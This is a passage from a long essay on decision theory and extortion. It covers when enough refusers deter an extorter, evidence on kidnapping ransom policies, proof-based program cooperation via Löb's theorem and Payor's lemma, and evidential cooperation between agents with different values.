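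Refusers who fall short of the threshold achieve nothing. If there are thirteen of them, they lose $130,000 between them and Alice carries on. With one more, she has no reason to start and nobody loses anything. UDT agents who know that they all reason alike can treat their decision as a single decision for the whole block. If the block makes up two-thirds of the targets, they should refuse. If it is smaller, they should pay, unless enough other people refuse for reasons of their own. Where a third of the targets are simply stubborn, the UDT agents need to supply only another third. (The same arithmetic would hold if each target refused with a probability of two-thirds, an option that belongs to a later debate.)

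One of Armstrong's readers suggested that UDT agents could set up a mutual defence fund and make their membership obvious. With Baumann's figures, a fund that promised to cover the full losses of fourteen refusers would need $140,000 in reserve, or $7,000 from each of the twenty targets. If Alice believed the promise, the fund would never have to pay out. Another reader thought the targets should jointly reward whichever of them would lose least by refusing. Neither scheme changes the threshold, but both make refusing less frightening.

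The reply to the fund was that it needs UDT agents to be a large part of the group, and that 10 of them among 1,000 CDT agents would still be vulnerable. Ten would indeed be too few, since Alice would collect $1,000,000 from the CDT agents and spend $5,000 punishing the UDT agents. Her extortion would be unprofitable only if at least 674 of the 1,010 agents refused to pay.

All this assumes that the extorter responds to profit and loss. One commenter doubted that prosecutors do, and compared a typical one to a short computer script that threatens many charges, seeks a reasonable conviction if the defendant pleads guilty, and otherwise seeks the harshest punishment it can. A defendant's signals would not affect such a script. Someone replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works and their bosses reward them for it, so enough failures would eventually change it. The first commenter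 agreed about the incentives but thought that a minority of refusers was too small to matter, and that prosecutors would change only if most defendants signaled that they would refuse, or if punishing refusers noticeably hurt the prosecutors.

The formula gives the same answer. If a punishment cost Alice only $50, she would make a profit until more than 95 percent of her targets refused, and if it cost nothing, she could carry on for as long as anybody paid. The commenter with the script thought that prosecuting someone on many charges costs hardly more than prosecuting him on a few, which would put American defendants close to the case where punishment costs nothing. But trials are expensive. Another reader cited estimates that more than 90 percent of cases end in plea bargains, and argued that the courts could not handle ten or twenty times as many trials. If so, each refusal would make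 the next punishment more expensive, and the share of refusers needed for deterrence would fall as more people refused. That reader vaguely recalled an attempt to organise the defendants in one court district to refuse all plea bargains, and guessed that it had failed because each defendant faced an almost literal prisoner's dilemma.

### Refusers whom the extorter can recognise

One commenter pointed out that ten UDT agents among a thousand others would be safe if they could credibly distinguish themselves. If Alice can tell exactly who will refuse, she has no reason to spend $500 on any of them, however few they are. But they would then protect only themselves, because she would go on threatening the payers, and her profit per threat is the same whether there are a thousand payers or one. Refusers she cannot recognise protect either the whole group or nobody.

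Most extorters would make some mistakes. Suppose Alice mistakes one in twenty payers for refusers and one in twenty refusers for payers. She can decide separately whether to threaten people who look like payers and people who look like refusers. Threatening those who look like refusers is worth it while (1 − *f*) × 1/20 × $1,000 exceeds *f* × 19/20 × $500, which holds until *f* reaches 2/21. For those who look like payers, the limit is 38/39.

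| Share who refuse | Whom Alice threatens | A refuser expects to lose | A payer expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 2/21 (about 10 percent)** | everybody | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| **Between 2/21 and 38/39** | those who look like payers | $500 | $950 |
| **Above 38/39 (about 97 percent)** | nobody | $0 | $0 |

So with fairly good recognition, refusers are safe once they make up about a tenth of the group, rather than two-thirds. Between that share and the one at which threats stop altogether, refusing is the better policy even for a target who ignores the rest of the group, provided that Alice judges him by his policy. The ten UDT agents are only 1 percent of their group, though, so Alice would have to be much more accurate before she spared them. She would gain as much from five payers who look like refusers as she would lose by punishing all ten agents, so her error rate would have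 to be below about 1 in 200.

Payers also have good reason to imitate refusers. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a clever enough UDT agent would make her resistance obvious, and the blackmailer would pick an easier target. The reply was that without a definite way to tell agents who will resist from agents who will pay, the blackmailer has to threaten her anyway, or everybody would claim to be like her. Even a sincere refuser can send an unclear signal. A doctor in Finland described how relatives of elderly patients threaten complaints and bad press unless a fairly healthy grandparent goes straight from the hospital to a nursing home, ahead of the queue. The doctor had never given in, but had sometimes made the decision the relatives wanted because it was medically right, and worried about how that looked.

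Another reply added that the blackmailer must be able to recognise the UDT agents, and the other targets must know that she can. If they don't know this and she lets a refuser off, they may conclude that she would let them off too. She may therefore punish someone she knows to be a refuser, purely because the other targets are watching.

### When a punishment pays for itself

Suppose each punishment also earns Alice a reputation worth *R* in future payments. Its net cost to her is then $500 − *R*, and the deterring share becomes 1,000/(1,500 − *R*). With *R* at $250, it rises from two-thirds to 80 percent. Once *R* reaches $500, no share of refusers is enough to stop her, because punishing them costs her nothing overall. Turning a future refuser into a payer gains her $1,000 and saves her the $500 cost of punishment, so *R* reaches $500 if each punishment has only a one in three chance of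 doing this.

However, a commenter on the 2014 post noted that a punishment would frighten only the CDT agents. Alice's reputation is therefore worth less to her as committed refusers make up more of the audience. If a punishment is worth $1,000 to her when nobody else is a committed refuser, and proportionally less as their share grows, the threshold is about 78 percent. A large enough group of refusers can still deter her, but it has to be larger than it would be without an audience.

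Armstrong returned to the topic of the audience in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, distinguishing four cases by the number of extorters and targets.

- **One extorter and one target.** His example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had no rivals of similar power to impress and only needed to convince each other. Neither could leave the contest, and it had no clear default. Armstrong thinks the result depended on particular decisions and personalities, and that there was no best way to behave.
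- **One extorter and many targets.** This is the case of the twenty targets, and extortion is at its strongest here.
- **Many extorters and one target.** A government may face any number of potential hostage-takers. It has good reason to resist even at great cost, since giving in would encourage the rest. An extorter has no other target to impress and gains nothing by carrying out a threat that has failed.
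- **Many of both.** Extorters and targets all want to look firm, and whether a particular extorter attacks may have nothing to do with the target in front of it. Armstrong expects several fairly stable outcomes and compares the situation to the game of hawk and dove, in which each player does best by standing firm against an opponent who backs down.

In the same post, Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, by which he means threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side improves its terms. A reputation for brinkmanship normally hurts the threatener, since other partners will offer fewer and worse deals. In the comments he proposed a test for telling the two apart. A threat is extortion if it would be worth making it to someone who certainly won't yield, and then carrying it out at a loss, as a warning to others.

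A reader asked about Walmart, which was big enough to demand cut-rate prices from its suppliers. Armstrong replied with an invented example in which it costs Walmart $1 to investigate a supplier, and no supplier will sell for less than $10. One supplier offers $10.50 and won't go lower. Walmart walks away and publicises its refusal, although buying from another supplier will now cost it at least $11, including the investigation. He counted this as extortion because Walmart accepts a loss to build a reputation, which is useful because small suppliers can't simply do business elsewhere.

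### Whether refusers could become common

If deterrence requires a large share of targets to refuse, it matters whether a small group of refusers could grow that large. The closest thing to a test is a simulation in Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). None of its games involves extortion, but Topper tested whether FDT agents spread when they compete with CDT agents. The conditions under which they did may help show when refusers would spread.

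In his main game, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90 percent of the time. An FDT agent works out that another FDT agent with the same signal will choose as it does, so it cooperates when the signal indicates FDT and defects otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 points, defectors 6.1, and cooperators 3.1.

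After every 100 rounds, the program copies 1 percent of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removes 1 percent, favouring low scorers. It also reassigns one agent in a thousand to a random type. FDT came to dominate, including in six further runs with random payoffs, but it needed a signal that was right about 65 percent of the time. At 60 percent or less, FDT agents never saw a benefit in cooperating, so they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents.

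Topper also tried starting with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. FDT still won within 1,500 generations, and he concluded that CDT is open to invasion and FDT is not. But when he switched off the random reassignment, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. FDT agents behaved like the others until the two groups were roughly equal in size, and only then began cooperating. Random reassignment pushes the types towards equal numbers whatever their scores, so it was probably a large part of why FDT agents became numerous enough to have an advantage.

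A second game, Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, is closer to Fiona's situation because the agent sees the result of a prediction before it acts. The predictor fills the box with the larger reward only if it expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will take only that one. With a predictor that was right 99 percent of the time and rewards of 10,000 and 1,000, FDT took over quickly even when the population began as entirely CDT. With random rewards and a random accuracy above 50 percent, FDT took over quickly in three of six runs. In a third game, where everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the population settled at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent CDT.

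These results would carry over to extortion only if Alice could recognise refusers. Topper's FDT agents give most of the benefit of their cooperation to each other because they can usually recognise each other. If Alice can't recognise refusers, UDT agents below the two-thirds threshold pay like everybody else, and above it nobody receives a threat, so payers and refusers do equally well in both cases and selection favours neither. If she misjudges only one agent in twenty, refusers lose $500 and payers lose $950 once refusers exceed a tenth of the group. Refusers would then spread, but they would need some other way of reaching a tenth first.

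Topper also assumes that two FDT agents with the same signal make the same choice. That is reasonable for copies of one program, but the simulation can't show how often agents of different origins are linked in this way.

### What hostage-takers do when governments refuse

Governments provide the best-studied real example. Armstrong remarked that a general refusal to negotiate with terrorists "seems to have served governments pretty well", but researchers who have counted kidnappings disagree about whether it has.

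The strongest support comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). It compares the United States and Britain, which publicly refuse to make concessions, with the rest of the European Union and with a set of countries that reportedly pay. Its statistical model assumes that the number of kidnappings varies randomly around an underlying rate, and estimates when that rate changed. Depending on the group of countries, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 percent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. Todd Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that a country which gives in to get one person back will have roughly one more taken.

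These countries' policies differ less in practice than on paper. Jenkins (2018) reports in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that, in the study's data for 2001 to 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 percent of cases with American hostages and 23.8 percent of cases with hostages from the paying countries. From 1978 to 2000, the American figure was higher, at 23.1 percent compared with 20.2 percent for the paying countries. Other governments made some of the concessions for American hostages on America's behalf, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Jenkins also notes that Israel has released thousands of prisoners in exchange for far fewer hostages, though a reader of Armstrong's post had cited it as a country that sends commandos, in contrast to France, which pays.

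Counts of kidnapping victims are evidence against this. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. There were 225 Americans, more than any other nationality, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. Jenkins summarises a 2015 study from the US military academy at West Point that also found that nationality affects what happens to hostages but not who is taken, because kidnappers mostly seize whoever is within reach.

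These findings conflict less than they seem to. A raw count doesn't adjust for how many Americans work in dangerous places, or include how many more would have been kidnapped if Washington had paid. Brandt and his colleagues tried to estimate that second number, so their conclusion depends on their model. Sandler himself expects Americans to remain the leading target whatever their government does. Jenkins thinks reconciling the results will take more work, but tentatively finds the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it. After kidnappings in 1969 and 1970, Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused such demands, and kidnappings continued there too. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in both countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly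 to the destruction of the groups responsible.

That asymmetry is roughly what the threshold predicts if kidnappers cannot choose their victims by nationality. Every payment makes it more profitable to seize a foreigner, while a country that refuses to pay is too small a part of the pool to deter anyone, and its citizens suffer for the refusal. According to New America, 41 of the 90 Western hostages murdered by their captors were American and 14 were British. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 25 percent of the Americans and 33 percent of the British. Jenkins observes that kidnappers sometimes kill American hostages to gain leverage over other countries whose citizens they hold, which is almost exactly Armstrong's communal blackmail. He also thinks that hatred of the United States explains part of the difference. Kidnappers who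 want revenge or publicity aren't practising extortion in the sense used here, and refusing to pay was unlikely to deter them.

In Argentina, guerrilla kidnappers could tell who would refuse to pay, and they moved on to other targets, as in the middle row of the table above. The government took a hard line from the first kidnappings, so the guerrillas turned to company executives, whose employers paid. The guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

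Governments, companies and defendants can coordinate openly, so these cases only partly show what agents without contact could achieve. They are some evidence of how an extorter responds to a given share of refusers, since her profit is the same whether the targets signed a treaty or each decided to refuse on its own, but they don't show that separate reasoning would produce that share. An isolated target has to estimate how many others will refuse if it does, and if it overestimates, it loses $10,000 for nothing.

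Isolation also takes away some of the extorter's power. Targets who cannot see each other cannot see Alice punish one of them, so a punishment warns the others only if they can work out that she would carry it out. Agents who can predict one another's refusals might well be able to predict that too.

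## Programs that prove they will refuse together, 2004 to 2026

A target that could read the other targets' decision rules would not have to estimate how many of them will refuse. Game theorists model this as a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the others' programs and then plays on the player's behalf. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of such a game a "program equilibrium".

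One program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described it in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and if either player submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, so neither player gains by switching.

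Alice's twenty targets could use the same trick. Suppose she knows how many of them would refuse but not which ones, so she has to threaten all twenty or nobody. Each target submits a program that refuses if the other nineteen programs are identical to it, and pays otherwise. If all twenty do this, Alice would lose $10,000 by threatening them, so she leaves them alone. A target can no longer benefit by planning to pay while the others refuse. If it submits a different program, the other nineteen pay as well, so Alice threatens everybody and that target loses $1,000.

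But one extra space in one target's code is enough to make all twenty pay. Barasz and colleagues liken a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could carry a list of acceptable codes, but targets who have never been in contact can't draw up that list beforehand.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that responds to what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express claims about programs. As long as those axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

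It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each needs a proof about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev settled the question with a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ", and let ⊢ φ mean that the axioms prove φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

In words, if the axioms prove that a proof of φ would guarantee φ, they prove φ itself. Now take two FairBots written in different programming languages. Let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would give a proof of each part, and so would make both programs cooperate:

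□(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*)

By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate. They can use different axioms, provided that their systems have enough in common. FairBots of different origins can prove from each other's code that they will choose alike, which Topper had to assume about his FDT agents.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste because FairBot could safely have defected. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Among Alice's targets, the unconditional cooperators are the stubborn people who refuse regardless of what anyone else does. If there were fourteen of them, targets built like PrudentBot would see that the group was already safe and would not refuse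 themselves.

A program that searches for proofs of any length may never finish. Critch (2016; published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. A bounded FairBot checks every proof up to some length, cooperates if one shows that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs still cooperate with each other if their length limits are high enough. Critch contrasts this with the earlier equilibria of Tennenholtz and others, which relied on testing whether two programs were equal.

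### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run its opponent's program and copy the result. Two programs that did only this would never finish, because each would keep simulating the other without end. Caspar Oesterheld published a remedy in 2019. With a small probability, say 5 percent, his program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations runs through 20 programs on average before one cooperates without simulating, and then all the others copy it. In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defected against Oesterheld's would get 10 points 5 percent of the time and 4 points otherwise, for an average of 4.3, well below the 7 points it would get by cooperating.

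This doesn't extend easily to twenty targets. If each program simulated the other nineteen 95 percent of the time, each simulation would start about 18 more, and the total would usually grow without end. To be sure of finishing, every program would have to refuse outright about 95 percent of the time, so its decision would rarely depend on what the others do. In 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer got around this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, so that simulations at the same depth stop together. They also showed that without a shared source, simulation can't produce every outcome that comparing code can.

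Sometimes only one side can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In the main example, a saver must decide whether to trust a company's AI system with $100,000. If she can't test the system, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can test it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six, the company cheats 7 percent of the time, and both are better off on average.

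Kovařík and colleagues show that if someone pays one player to simulate the other, the simulated player in effect moves first. So if Alice, the extorter, simulates Bob, his best policy is to refuse, and if Bob simulates Alice, her best policy is to threaten. But if simulating is free or costs something, both of the original equilibria survive, because a player who already knows what the other will do gains nothing by checking.

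The model also assumes that the simulator always makes the best reply to what it learns. This rules out the case a lone refuser has most reason to fear, in which Alice sees that Bob will refuse and threatens him anyway.

### Payor's lemma

With more than two agents, proofs in the style of FairBot become long, because each agent has to consider what every other agent can prove about the rest. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives a shorter argument for groups, based on a lemma by James Payor:

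If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

The proof takes six lines and uses two rules about provability. The first is that if the axioms prove something, they also prove that a proof of it exists. The second is that a proof of an implication, together with a proof of its premise, gives a proof of its conclusion.

In the table below, *x* stands for "every target refuses". A proof of *x* is "reliable" if its existence ensures that every target refuses, so □*x* → *x* means that any proof of *x* would be reliable.

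| Line | Why it holds | What it means for the targets |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If *x* is true, it is true whether or not there is a proof | If every target refuses, a proof that they all refuse would be reliable |
| **2.** ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | Both rules, applied to line 1 | If there is a proof that they all refuse, there is a proof that it would be reliable |
| **3.** ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | The assumption of the lemma | If there is a proof of reliability, every target refuses |
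| **4.** ⊢ □*x* → *x* | Lines 2 and 3 | A proof that they all refuse would be reliable |
| **5.** ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) | The first rule, applied to line 4 | There is a proof of reliability |
| **6.** ⊢ *x* | Lines 3 and 5 | Every target refuses |

Critch estimates that proving group cooperation takes about eighteen lines if the proof first establishes Löb's theorem. In a companion post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), he reads □*x* → *x* as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. He points out that this isn't trivial, because a formal verifier can have bugs and a group of people can fail to understand itself.

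### Targets with different values

The targets have to supply only line 3, which they do through their programs. Each target submits a program that refuses if it can prove that a proof of joint refusal would be reliable, and pays otherwise. If all twenty programs follow this rule, a proof of reliability would make them all refuse, as line 3 requires. The rest follows by logic, so all twenty refuse Alice. The programs may use different proof systems, as long as each includes Peano arithmetic. When the systems differ, Critch takes □ to mean that every member of the group can prove the statement.

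The proof contains no utility function, so one target may be protecting its savings and another a forest, and neither has to care about the other's goal. Their values matter only when they decide whether to adopt the rule. The only preference they need to share then is that they would rather face no threat than pay, which is true by definition of anyone who faces extortion.

As it stands, the rule fails if even one target always pays, because *x* is then false. But the targets can choose a weaker *x*, such as "at least fourteen targets refuse". If at least fourteen of them follow the rule for this *x*, and the others can verify that they do, the same six lines show that at least fourteen will refuse. Alice then loses money by threatening the group, whatever the remaining six do.

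If only thirteen follow the rule and the other seven always pay, the thirteen pay too. Anyone who can read the programs can prove that there won't be fourteen refusers. If the axioms also proved that a proof of fourteen refusers would be reliable, then by Löb's theorem they would prove that there will be fourteen, a contradiction. So as long as the axioms are consistent, the thirteen find no proof of reliability, and each loses $1,000 instead of $10,000.

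A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that under such rules, an agent that could prove there was no proof of joint cooperation would have to cooperate, because any claim about what such a proof would guarantee would then be true by default. This would be self-destructive, since the agent would cooperate exactly when it knew cooperation was hopeless. The answer in the thread was that this can't happen, because by Löb's theorem a consistent system never proves that something has no proof.

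Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) describes other ways to organise a group. In one, each agent tries to prove that everyone else will cooperate if its own cooperation is provable. In another, the group relies on a trusted leader or process, which acts only after verifying that its action will lead all of them to cooperate. Using a leader or process simplifies the logic, but Payor warned that it is open to manipulation when the verification is unreliable. An extorter could stop twenty agents from refusing by tampering with the one process they all rely on.

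While writing these down, Payor began to suspect they were closer to Löb's theorem than he had hoped. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that he was right for two agents, because his condition for cooperating is then logically equivalent to the original FairBot's. Payor's version may still be easier to reason about. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) analyses both versions with a method that tracks imagined situations inside imagined situations. The paper has to go four levels deep to show that two FairBots cooperate by the old route, but only two with Payor's condition. Two levels amount to "I imagine you imagining me", which seems closer to what a person could do.

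### The same proof for extorters

The lemma holds for every statement *x*, so extorters can use it too. Suppose there are many extorters, and let *y* be "every extorter makes its threat and carries it out against anyone who refuses". Each extorter submits a program that does its part in *y* if it can prove that a proof of *y* would be reliable. The same six-line proof then shows that every extorter will threaten and will punish anyone who refuses.

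Both proofs can succeed at once, because *x* is only about what targets do and *y* is only about what extorters do. If Alice and her twenty targets all submitted programs of this kind, every target would refuse and Alice would punish them all. She would lose $10,000 and the targets would lose a total of $200,000, which is the worst outcome the game allows, even though each side had coordinated perfectly.

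The targets could protect themselves by including Alice's behaviour in their statement, so that *x* becomes "at least fourteen targets refuse and Alice makes no threat". If her program makes threats only when they are profitable, the targets can prove what they need, and they refuse. If her program threatens and punishes whatever they do, their new *x* is false, no proof of reliability exists, and they pay. Under this more cautious rule the targets avoid the disaster, but they give in to any extorter who is firmly enough committed to her threat.

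A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) thinks that choosing *x* should involve a value judgement. If *x* is bad and an agent brings it about only because it believes *x* will happen, the commenter calls this "harmful fatalism". The commenter also suggests that a new coalition should ask whether it endorses what its members would be hoping for together. But targets and extorters would each endorse their own plan, so this question doesn't decide between them. Critch has since used the lemma in an argument about moral norms, where the choice of *x* matters just as much.

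Barasz and colleagues hint at the same problem in the two-player case. They explain that two FairBots cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and otherwise defects. If a programmer reverses the rule, so that a program defects when it can prove that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates, two such programs defect. In both cases, Löb's theorem leads the programs to take the action that requires a proof.

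This causes some trouble for a cautious extorter such as Alice, whose program makes threats only if it can prove that the targets will pay. Targets who follow Payor's rule pay when they find no proof of reliability. Her program would therefore have to prove that no such proof exists, which Peano arithmetic can't do unless she adds the assumption that it is consistent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports the same obstacle in trying to prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot avoids it by using a stronger set of axioms for that part of its reasoning, and Alice's program could do the same.

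### Which outcomes are stable

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, similar to older ones for repeated games. If two players can reach an outcome with some pair of strategies, including randomized ones, and it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to, then some program equilibrium produces that outcome.

In the original game, Alice can make Bob lose at least $1,000 by always threatening him, and he can limit his loss to $1,000 by paying. Bob can keep Alice from gaining anything by always refusing, and she can avoid a loss by leaving him alone. The game has two equilibria, one where she threatens and he pays and one where she makes no threat. Programs can sustain both, because neither player does worse in them than the outcome they can guarantee themselves.

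Programs can also reach equilibria that the table in the first section didn't have. In one, Alice threatens Bob half the time and Bob always pays, so she gains $500 on average and he loses $500. Their programs can enforce this arrangement. If Bob submits anything but the expected program, Alice's program always threatens him, and if Alice submits anything but the expected program, Bob's always refuses. In a more wasteful equilibrium, Alice threatens 55 percent of the time and Bob refuses one threat in eleven, losing everything he has when he does. She gains $475 on average and he loses $1,000, but he couldn't do better by submitting a different program. The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria Alice and Bob would settle on, which depends partly on who commits first.

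So far, only one player at a time has considered switching strategies, but a coalition against extortion switches as a group. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group of players can change their strategies together so that every member gains. Barasz and colleagues credit Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz with a way to protect cooperation against coalitions of defectors when many agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Their strong mediated equilibrium uses a mediator, a reliable party that players may authorise to act for them and whose actions depend on which players have done so. A mediator for Alice's targets could refuse on behalf of those who signed up if there were at least fourteen of them, and otherwise pay.

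Whether targets gain by switching as a group depends on Alice's program. Suppose it counts the refusers and makes threats only if there are at most thirteen. If all twenty targets pay, nobody gains by refusing alone, but fourteen who switch together stop the threats and save $1,000 each. Universal payment is therefore an equilibrium against this program, but not a strong one. Universal refusal is a strong equilibrium because no target can do better than receive no threat, and Alice could not profit by bribing some of them to pay her. The bribes would cost her as much as the payments brought in, and she would still have to punish the rest.

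Now suppose Alice's program threatens and punishes regardless of how many refuse. Fourteen targets who switched together would each lose $10,000, and Alice has no reason to switch with them because she already collects the full $20,000. Universal payment is therefore now a strong equilibrium too. As long as everyone pays, this program costs Alice no more than the one that counts refusers, and it removes the targets' reason to act as a group.

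### From proofs to real targets

These programs are far from usable by people, governments or companies. Barasz and colleagues describe theirs as often very far from efficient. A program that searched for a proof by trying every string of 100 symbols from an alphabet of 20 would have to check about 10¹³⁰ candidates. A target that already has Payor's lemma can skip most of this search and check six lines. It must still show that enough of the other programs follow the rule. That is easy if their programmers wrote them in a recognisable form, but no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do.

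Payor's lemma also does not limit the length of proofs. When a commenter asked about a bounded version, Critch conjectured one in which the agents use short, medium and long proofs in different places, but said he had not yet worked out the calculations precisely. Payor, too, called unlimited proofs unrealistic, because agents have limited time to reason about each other.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma also do not extend to every game. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers matching pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. When programs of FairBot's general kind play it, there is no Nash equilibrium, because whatever mixture of programs one player uses, the other can find a reply that wins almost every time. Extortion involves a little of the same conflict. A target would like to pass for a refuser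 and still be able to pay if threatened, while the extorter would like to know whether the target would really refuse.

Uncertainty is perhaps a bigger problem than length. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it depends on exactly how strong the agents' proof systems are. Two agents might each be nearly certain that the other's axioms are sound and still fail to cooperate because one set is slightly stronger. The reasoning behind Löb's theorem also fails for probabilities, because someone can be confident that their belief about *x* is accurate while thinking *x* very unlikely.

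Payor's lemma is more promising here. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) replaces "there is a proof of *x*" with "the agent's probability for *x* is above a fixed constant" and proves a version of the lemma in nearly the same steps. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that this is possible because the original proof uses only the two basic rules, so it works in much weaker logics than Löb's theorem does. The author later called the post's framing somewhat confused but stood by some of its core ideas.

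The value of that constant matters to targets of extortion. If being willing to pay would guarantee that Bob is threatened, he should refuse only if he is more than 90 percent sure that enough others will refuse too, because he would risk $10,000 to save $1,000. A target with $100,000 to lose would need to be more than 99 percent sure. A group could use the threshold of its most cautious member, but then it might never be confident enough to refuse.

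Targets who have never been in contact also have no code to read. They can prove what a certain kind of program would do, but they have to guess whether the other targets are running that kind of program, and their conclusion is no more certain than that guess. Suppose Bob is 80 percent sure that he has described the other nineteen correctly, and would expect them to pay if he were wrong. Even with a perfect proof, he can be only 80 percent sure that they will refuse, which is 10 percentage points less than he needs in order to refuse.

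## Cooperation between agents with different values, 2017 to 2026

Targets who cannot read each other's programs can still reason from their similarity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described this reasoning in 1983 and called it superrationality. The "super" refers to including everyone, as in "superorganism", not to unusual intelligence.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* simplifies Hofstadter's example. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D, without talking to each other. Anyone who sends C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who sends D gets $5. Sending D therefore earns a participant $5 more than sending C, whatever the others do. But each participant gets $38 if everyone sends C and only $5 if everyone sends D. The letter also says that the organiser chose the participants because they think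 in similar ways about puzzles like this one.

A participant who believes this can treat her own answer as evidence about the other nineteen, as the twins did in the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter compared this to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. They work out the answer rather than choose it, and everyone who does so correctly gets the same one. The evidence doesn't have to be strong. If sending C raises the probability that each of the others sends C by *x*, it raises the amount she can expect from them by $38 × *x*, which is more than $5 once *x* is above about 13 percentage points.

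A participant must not know what the others have chosen. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who has watched many of these games tells the participants what the others will do. One participant hears that 18 of her 19 fellow players will send D. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so she sends D as well. The others do the same after hearing similar news, and the forecast comes true. An updateless participant would have settled on C before hearing the forecast and would keep to it. Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little among people on Earth because they usually know a good deal about each other already.

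### Helping strangers' values

Oesterheld's 2017 paper applies the idea to agents who could never meet. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and it later became known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In ECL, an agent promotes distant agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote its own.

Physics gives some reason to think that the universe is vast or infinite. If it is, it probably contains other agents who think about choices much as we do but want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can do 1 unit of good for her own cause, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy lives. Far away, someone who values art lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of misery that she could easily relieve. Both causes would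 gain more if each person worked for the other's cause instead of her own. Neither can affect the other, but if they reason alike, one person's decision to help the other's cause is evidence that the other will do the same.

In this kind of cooperation, unlike in an ordinary trade, an agent can receive help from someone other than the agent it helped. In another of Oesterheld's games, six people stand in a circle, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. A participant has reason to give if the person behind her reasons as she does, even though the person in front can do nothing for her. Free riders are not much of a problem. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents don't correlate with us at all. If a billion others do correlate with us, and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

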